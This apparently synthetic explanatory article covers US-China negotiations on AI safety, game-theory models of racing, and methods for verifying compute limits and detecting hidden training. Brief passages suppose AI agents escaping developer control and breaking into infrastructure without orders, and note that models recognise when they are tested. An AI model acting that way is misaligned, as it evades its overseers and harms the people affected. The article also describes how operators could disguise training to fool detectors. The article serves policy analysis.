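# International Negotiation on AI Safety Standards and Verification Between Rivals

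## What could rivals agree on about AI safety?

In international negotiations on AI safety, competing states and companies try to agree on ways to limit the dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to all of them. These dangers include attacks on infrastructure, AI help in building biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that escape their developer's control. The talks mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

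The United States and China matter most because most frontier development happens there. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in six months. A deal between the two countries would still leave everyone else free to continue, so a joint pause might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek train the models and can make promises to one another, but they cannot bind a government or a competitor that stays out. International bodies could host talks, write standards or send inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for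 nuclear material.

Most proposals for binding rules target compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute is a convenient target because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

Any binding rule also raises the question of how one party would know what another is doing. Monitoring means collecting information about another party's activity, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party keeps its commitments. Photographing a data centre by satellite is monitoring, but the photograph alone cannot show that nobody inside is training a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim of verification as greater confidence that the other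 side follows the rules, which is a lower bar than certainty.

### A ladder of agreements

Possible agreements run from a conversation to a halt, and each step asks more of the parties.

| Agreement | What a party gives up | What the others would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials' time and some hints about its own worries | Nothing |
| Incident warnings | The option of hiding an accident | Whether warnings arrive and whether they are true |
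| Shared testing standards | Freedom to release a model without the agreed tests | That the tested model is the one in use |
| Declared training runs | Secrecy about the size and timing of its runs | That the declarations are accurate and complete |
| Verified limits | Training above a set amount of compute | Where the chips are and what they are computing |
| Pause | Progress in capability, and any chance to catch up or pull ahead | That no secret programme exists |

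An incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn another of a serious AI accident or attack, would probably be harder to make work than it looks. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without orders, the US government would have to admit that an American developer had lost control of it, and the Chinese government would have to believe the admission. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in the same article, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

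Testing standards raise the first serious verification problem. Two governments can swap advice on how to test models without taking on any obligations, but if they adopt a common standard, each needs evidence that the other's developers ran the tests on the model they actually released. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep the model and test data private. But they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Evaluation methods are also immature, so even an authentic test result may be weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

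A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did for declared training runs. A verifier could repeat a sample of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust, then check whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a large hidden run. This gets harder if a developer splits one run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart mention clusters of around 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres too.

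A verified limit adds a compute threshold, a quantity of training compute above which a rule applies. Finke stresses that such a cap slows development without stopping it, because better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same compute. None of the arms and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse, though most regulate how one state may leave. For an AI agreement, he recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a signatory could leave before an outsider finished building a facility to overtake it.

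A limit on training compute becomes a pause if the threshold is low enough and some research is banned. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone AI far smarter than people, have drafted such an agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already on the market, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so developers have already passed the scale at which new runs would be banned. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research on better training algorithms, because they could make up for the missing compute. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak sensitive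 information. They propose building up to the full agreement in stages.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a milder design in its scenario Plan A. In the economist Gan's summary (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

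In early December 2026, diplomacy is still at the two most basic steps. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their presidents also agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find this agreement in any written statement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI), and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Citing Politico, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies this month, wants a safety pact by November 2027 and needs both powers' approval.

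### Three games

Whether better verification would move the parties up this ladder depends on what each party wants. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has three simple models of the situation.

Gan works through one of them with numbers. A country values its survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at a further 4. It expects half of that control if both sides race or both hold back. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if nobody races, 20 percent if one country does and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from the country's payoff and restraint subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and racing alone is worth (1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The table gives one country's payoff in each case.

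| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Racing gives each country a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0, although each would prefer the 2.5 they would get if neither raced. Verification can change this. If a country races in secret and gets caught in time, its rival starts racing again and its payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*), which falls below 2.5 once *q* passes about 32 percent. That is a surprisingly low threshold, but Gan warns that a country that cheats anyway at that level of monitoring still succeeds 68 percent of the time.

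A rival must also discover cheating early enough to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the fear that a state could suddenly leave an agreement and gain a decisive advantage. If governments find that plausible, an agreement that relies on verification alone becomes unstable. But with checks in nearly real time, a cheating state might have only hours before it was discovered.

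If a country instead thinks that racing alone carries the same 40 percent risk of catastrophe as both countries racing, and nothing else changes, Gan's formulas produce a stag hunt. The game is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Country races | 2.2 | 1.0 |

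Here a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat, since it gets 2.5 from restraint and 2.2 from racing alone. It races only out of fear that the rival will race. Restraint is the better choice once the country is more than two-thirds sure that the rival is holding back, and verification can provide that confidence.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which it calls a trust dilemma, and that even the winner risks war, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. It assigns payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone (the printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, contradicting the text). With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a country thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more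 than about 11 percent. This threshold differs from two-thirds only because the chosen payoffs differ, and nobody has measured the real ones. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead assumes that governments care more about their lead than about absolute safety, and so concludes that they face a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much leaders fear what would happen if their own AI efforts succeeded. Negotiators may not need to settle that question. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which deals with companies, points out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, so an agreement strong enough for a prisoner's dilemma should work in either case.

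To see how Deadlock differs, suppose a country believes that racing adds no danger, so the risk stays at 10 percent in every case, and expects to end a contested race with 80 percent of the control.

| Deadlock | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Country races | 3.7 | 3.0 |

A country in deadlock prefers a race between both sides (3.0) to restraint by both (2.5). Even perfect verification would not change its choice, because it still gets 3.0 if it cheats and is caught. It also would not help pay for inspectors. In Gan's model, a country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from mutual restraint, and that gain is 1.5 in his prisoner's dilemma but negative in deadlock. Gan assumes preferences that rule out deadlock, so his results apply only to countries that already want a deal. One country in deadlock is enough to block an agreement,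 even if the other would accept every inspection.

### Four reasons to refuse

A government or developer that rejects an agreement may not want restraint at all, a situation called deadlock. Taking part in negotiations does not prove that it wants restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how states also use arms talks to gain an advantage over a rival. In the naval treaties between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own.

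Another government may want restraint but have no way to verify it. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of research before anyone can use them. They argue that giving inspectors access can often substitute for the missing technology, for example by letting them count chips in data centres before new hardware is ready.

Rivals may also be unwilling to give inspectors access, because inspections that prove compliance can reveal secrets the other side could exploit. This problem is known as the transparency-security trade-off. For example, inspectors counting chips might learn which security systems protect the building, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes.

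The remaining obstacle is domestic opposition. A leader who wants a deal and accepts inspectors may still fail to get it past a legislature, the security services or industry. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an arms control agreement that no significant faction in Congress would oppose.

Governments have little reason to be candid about which of these reasons applies to them, because "we could never verify it" sounds better in public than "we expect to win". A concrete offer of inspections can help to distinguish between the reasons. A government that lacks only a means of checking should take the offer seriously, and one that worries about its secrets has reason to negotiate over which rooms the inspectors may enter. If a government rejects every version of the offer, deadlock or domestic problems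 become the more likely explanation.

Weisiger, a political scientist who writes about nuclear weapons, thinks that people debating arms control often turn to inspection methods too soon, before asking whether the two sides are open to a deal. Leaders have to believe that failing to agree would have serious consequences for them, and in the Cold War it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to convince them.

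Even a leader who wants a safety agreement has a reason to hide it, because a rival who notices the eagerness may demand concessions in return, perhaps in an unrelated dispute. Weisiger sees the same logic in the military hotline between Washington and Beijing, because the more the Americans stress its importance, the more useful it becomes for China to show resolve by leaving a call unanswered. Pressure from other countries and international organisations can spare both sides from having to ask first, though he expects only limited results from it.

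## What could inspectors check about AI development today?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that each government must declare every training run on its territory above a compute threshold. The US and the European Union have already tried similar rules at home. A US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until the government rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But both rules relied on the developers' own figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out, and neither the US nor the EU set up an independent way to check them.

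A rival's inspectors would also need to count the other country's chips, find the data centres that house them, work out what the chips were computing and confirm that each declared run happened as described.

How hard this is depends on how large and how slow a hidden run would have to be. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100, would together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second if training used 40 percent of their capacity. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. The table gives the times for other clusters and thresholds.

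| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies supply their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these sites could register each chip and follow it to a data centre.

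Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, still enough to fill a hundred clusters of 10,000. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15 percent of the chips. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips leave no formal records, and that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement starts or refuse to let anyone track the ones in military data centres.

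Satellites can find some of the missing sites by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at roughly 10,000 H100s or their equivalent.

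That figure rests on a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of software that detects data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four misses are too few to establish a lower limit, and intelligence agencies may do better with classified tools. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records would help only a little, because although a utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and several hundred ordinary data centres also produce one.

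If satellites can detect only clusters of 10,000 chips or more, they are fairly safe to rely on for catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A smaller cluster would need more than nine months to finish the run, and in that time an employee might talk or a foreign agency might notice something. Satellites are almost useless for catching a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban new runs, because 1,000 chips can finish one in a month. Even at the higher threshold, satellites alone would not be enough, because a developer might spread one large run over several small sites.

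### What were the chips doing?

Inside a known data centre, inspectors have to tell training from inference (running a finished model for its users). The two leave different physical traces. In training, a chip passes data forward through the model, works backward to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Inference uses only the forward pass, which takes about half as much calculation as the backward pass.

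In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether software could still recognise training when the operator was trying to disguise it. Several researchers have since done so. Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which track things such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and their classifier (a program that learns to sort workloads into types) recognised training with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise disguised training. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguises when the classifier had not yet been trained on them.

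A more basic weakness is that the operator's own software reads the counters and could report false numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe to the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Their detector at first caught the hardest of four disguises only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters raised the rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

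A detector trained on known ways of disguising forbidden work may miss new ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore describes a detector trained only on recordings of permitted work, which flags anything that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

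The recording of permitted work is the weak point, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's chips. Inspectors will notice if they forget to include some permitted activity, because the detector will raise constant alarms. But if the operator tampers with the recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Running known training as a test exposes some of these failures, but not all.

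False alarms would also be much more frequent at full scale. One every 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but at that rate 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting on any of them.

Inspectors could instead put one power meter on the whole building. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power supply and used a method from sonar to follow this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, they detected 96 percent or more of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent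 of five-minute observations, but monitoring for a full day still detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 to 267 percent more compute. If that increase held for large models, the 290-day run would take at least 560 days.

These results are encouraging, but they come from laboratory conditions. The two probe experiments each used a single chip, Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight chips at a time, and the power data for the whole building came from a computer model. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger the meter.

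### Confirming a declared run

Power measurements can show that training took place, but they cannot show whether the operator trained the model that it declared. Inspectors can check this by repeating part of the calculation. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way for scientists to prove that they carried out a training run. They divide the run into short segments and save the model at the start and end of each one, along with a record of the data used. They then publish a hash of these files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. After the hash is published, a random draw decides which segments to check. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the model saved at the start, repeats the training steps and measures how much the result differs from the model saved at the end, relative to how much the model changed during the segment.

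Because the operator cannot predict which segments will be checked, a few checks can be enough to catch false ones. If a tenth of the segments are false, the chance that 30 random checks miss all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. However, an operator might choose code and data so that the segments repeat correctly but the declaration is still misleading, and researchers do not yet have reliable tests for this.

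Inspectors must also show that the declared runs account for all the computing that the data centre did, and small errors matter a great deal. In a year, the 10,000 chips in the example perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors cannot explain 10 percent of that, the unexplained computing exceeds the European threshold for an entire training run. The same gap results if they assume that the chips work at 40 percent of capacity when the operator has reached 44 percent without telling them.

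### Six layers of verification

No single method covers every step, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers that could back one another up. Inspectors would need to check whether declared work was reported accurately, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres did undeclared work, and whether hidden data centres exist. A cheater needs to evade the checks on only one of these points, so an inspection system is about as strong as its weakest part.

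| Layer | What it would do | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of their own work | Basic versions are common; no version is secure enough for a treaty |
| Network taps | Devices capture the data that chips exchange | Proposed, with a detailed design for a related device |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat declared work | Prototypes on single chips |
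| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations safely | In use in other fields |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | In use in other fields |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another's AI projects | Intelligence agencies already have the tools |

The first layer relies on attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of what it is running. Secure boot makes the chip start only with approved system software. That software can log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key stored in the hardware, so inspectors can tell which chip produced the log and whether anyone has altered it. In principle this gives inspectors the clearest view, but a rival would have to trust the chip itself. Chinese and American inspectors might each suspect a back door in the other country's designs. Chips without strong enough security would need replacing.

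Inspectors applying a compute threshold would ideally have a tamper-proof counter of operations inside each chip. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding software faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari found no working prototype of a secure version. He cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the counter. A government that ordered the work now could expect to wait five and a half to eight years.

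Network taps could work with chips already in use. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, devices intercept the data passing between chips, and both sides inspect the devices beforehand. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their device would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passes. The operator would keep the original data and the inspectors would receive only the hashes, so they would not learn the operator's secrets. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

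This design is meant to stop the operator of a secret training run from getting the results out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. It works only if guards also prevent people from carrying out a disk or setting up a hidden transmitter. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, so it would be cheap for two governments to try together.

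The third layer, which combines the power meters with repeated calculations, still lacks clusters that both sides trust enough to repeat the work on, and tamper-proof equipment for real data centres. Baker and colleagues also want a better way to predict how efficiently a given cluster should run (the 40 percent in the example).

The remaining layers depend on people and could start soonest. A large secret project needs many employees, and any of them might report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests that an offer of asylum could extend to a whistleblower's family, which would matter greatly to someone exposing a state programme. Interviews need little equipment,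 but a small and loyal team might lie successfully, and lie detectors are not reliable enough to settle the matter. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but a government that accuses its rival using secret sources may find it hard to convince anyone else.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. For now, inspectors could learn a lot about large, declared data centres whose owners cooperate. They would depend mainly on informants and spies to find undeclared ones.

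### Why tests, deployment and research are harder to check

A safety test leaves no physical trace comparable to a long training run's, and inspectors may learn little even from an authentic result. Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that no current method can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. He would use tests mainly as an alarm. If models improve while nobody is supposed to be improving them, inspectors have a reason to investigate.

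Rules on deployment are hard to verify because running a model takes little hardware. According to Barnett, a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk, so a developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Inspectors might use software to scan what people ask a model and what it answers, as many AI companies already do to catch misuse. But this would require reading private conversations on a huge scale, users could disguise their requests, and copies running on unknown chips would not be scanned at all.

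Research is even harder to check, because many new ideas start with tiny experiments. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers produced around half of the technical innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world.

Inspectors could review the code of every training run on large clusters for undeclared methods. Researchers eventually need such clusters because ideas that work in a small experiment often fail at full scale. Interviews are also feasible, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Of 28 possible measures, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects, and automated checks of code and model use to work best in declared companies.

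The small number of experts will matter less as AI systems take over more of the research. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model, but very few staff who might reveal it. For this reason, Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem.

### How a fixed threshold loses its value

A compute threshold is a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate every year as algorithms improve. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest rate, or in seven months at the fastest. A secret project could then train it in 290 days on 1,000 chips, far too few for satellites to detect reliably, and after another tenfold improvement the hardware would fit in the container.

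The compute used to train frontier models is also growing, doubling about every six months according to Ansari, so a fixed threshold covers more and more runs of ordinary size. Raising the threshold keeps the number manageable but lets through models that would recently have counted as dangerous, while lowering it to catch those models means inspecting many more and much smaller sites. The published proposals for bans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set thresholds anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

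Developers can also improve a trained model's answers by running it for longer on each problem, which a rule that counts only training compute would miss. If long runs make a permitted model dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference as well, although Barnett thinks large, already monitored clusters might be the only places with enough chips for such long runs.

Governments could slow the decline by restricting research into more efficient training, but that would require the checks on research that are hardest to carry out. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could prevent violations indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can learn about dangerous abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

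## Why do rivals refuse inspections when both want restraint?

Inspectors can check little inside a data centre without the help of the government that controls it. A government that wants restraint and has nothing to hide may still refuse to help, because inspections can expose its military weaknesses. Someone who searches a military base for forbidden weapons, for example, also finds out how to attack the base. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this transparency-security trade-off explains why states have rarely agreed to limit their weapons, even when an agreement would have saved both sides a great deal of money.

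### A minimum and a maximum of openness

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states in a dispute, one of which could build new weapons that the other wants to prevent. In each round, the state that fears the weapons either takes costly action, such as an invasion or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a peaceful settlement. The state that could arm decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to build weapons anyway. Without a deal, it keeps inspectors out and builds, because new weapons would force its rival to offer more. Under a deal, it stops building and gets better terms, which it loses if its rival catches it cheating.

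Each state needs a reason to keep its side of the deal. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state is better off complying, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or race. If the inspecting state's own satellites and spies cannot provide enough monitoring, a deal is possible only when some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

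To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that keeping the deal is worth 6 to each state. For the inspected state, cheating is worth 10 if it succeeds and 2 if inspectors discover it in time. If *p* is the chance of discovery, cheating is worth 10 − 8*p* on average, so it is no better than keeping the deal once *p* reaches 50 percent. For the inspecting state, turning on its rival is worth 3 with no inside knowledge, and more if its inspectors have seen a lot. That value is 3 + 4*p* if the inspected sites hold few other secrets and 3 + 8*p* if they hold many.

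| Chance of discovering cheating | Inspected state's payoff from cheating | Inspecting state's payoff from turning on its rival (few secrets) | The same (many secrets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 75% | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 100% | 2 | 7 | 11 |

With few secrets nearby, the inspecting state has no reason to break the deal until *p* passes 75 percent, so any level of inspection between 50 and 75 percent will work. With many secrets, it would rather exploit what it knows once *p* passes 37.5 percent, which is below the 50 percent needed to deter cheating. Both states want a deal, but a commitment problem prevents it, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors will have seen.

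The states could avoid the problem if satellites and spies alone discovered half of all cheating, because they would not need inspectors. They could also avoid it if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. They could then add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile, so a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this result remarkably counterintuitive, since people usually assume that a strong temptation to cheat rules out an agreement.

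Under the model, a refusal to admit inspectors also appears to be weak evidence of cheating. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, a state stays closed to protect its position in a future conflict, even when everyone already knows it is arming.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work so well that outsiders learned of it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

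Convincing inspections in Iraq would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was meanwhile helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

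Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the transparency-security trade-off, Iraq would have accepted any inspection and there would have been no war. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence because it assumes that Washington would have believed a clean result. The case also departs from their model, in which each state knows how much inspections would harm the other's security. Coe and Vaynman themselves say that American leaders were largely unaware of what Saddam feared, so misunderstanding may explain part of the failure.

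The great powers ran into a similar problem between the world wars. They agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years and spies could easily count them. Land and air forces were harder to limit. A factory that made commercial aircraft could soon switch to bombers, so only inspectors could tell whether a country was keeping to its limits. France believed inspectors could check this, since inspections of Germany after 1919 had worked.

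Britain refused inspections. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far the country's stocks of war material had run down. The government worried less about an attack than that France might stop believing Britain's promise of help against Germany, on which it relied. Inspections can therefore be dangerous even when they reveal a country's weakness to its allies.

During the Cold War, most arms control agreements covered weapons that each superpower could count with its own satellites. Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers were too easy to hide, so limiting them required inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed access to almost any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology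 and radar.

The United States later proposed a less revealing form of inspection, with access to a single production plant and a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the forbidden type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders changed their minds about which secrets mattered after deciding that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987.

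The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but it does not show how often the trade-off was the main reason talks failed. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, explains the history differently. It argues that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that these conditions held only from the late Cold War until post-Soviet optimism collapsed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring makes trust in the rival's intentions unnecessary. The 1987 treaty fits both accounts. If AMC Insights is right, better inspection methods will achieve little until relations improve, whereas under Coe and Vaynman's theory, rivals have a reason to work on those methods now.

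### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked which technologies make the trade-off worse, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their answer to AI. Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, given what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more integrated it is, the more inspectors discover that has nothing to do with the agreement.

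Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapon technologies as high or low on each scale and compared the ratings with the record of negotiations. Some technologies appear more than once because they changed over time, so there are 29 cases.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements met few technical obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones. |
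| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections where needed. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites. Almost no agreements. |

Satellites moved from the category best suited to arms control to the worst. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from weapons. By the late 1970s, armed forces and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The United States refused but struggled to offer a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

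The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves and reduced each scale to two values. They also concede that in several cases, such as hypersonic vehicles, they cannot separate the effect of the technology from other causes. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile agreements of the 1970s, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the Soviet Union having begun to put its missiles in silos, where they no longer looked like space rockets.

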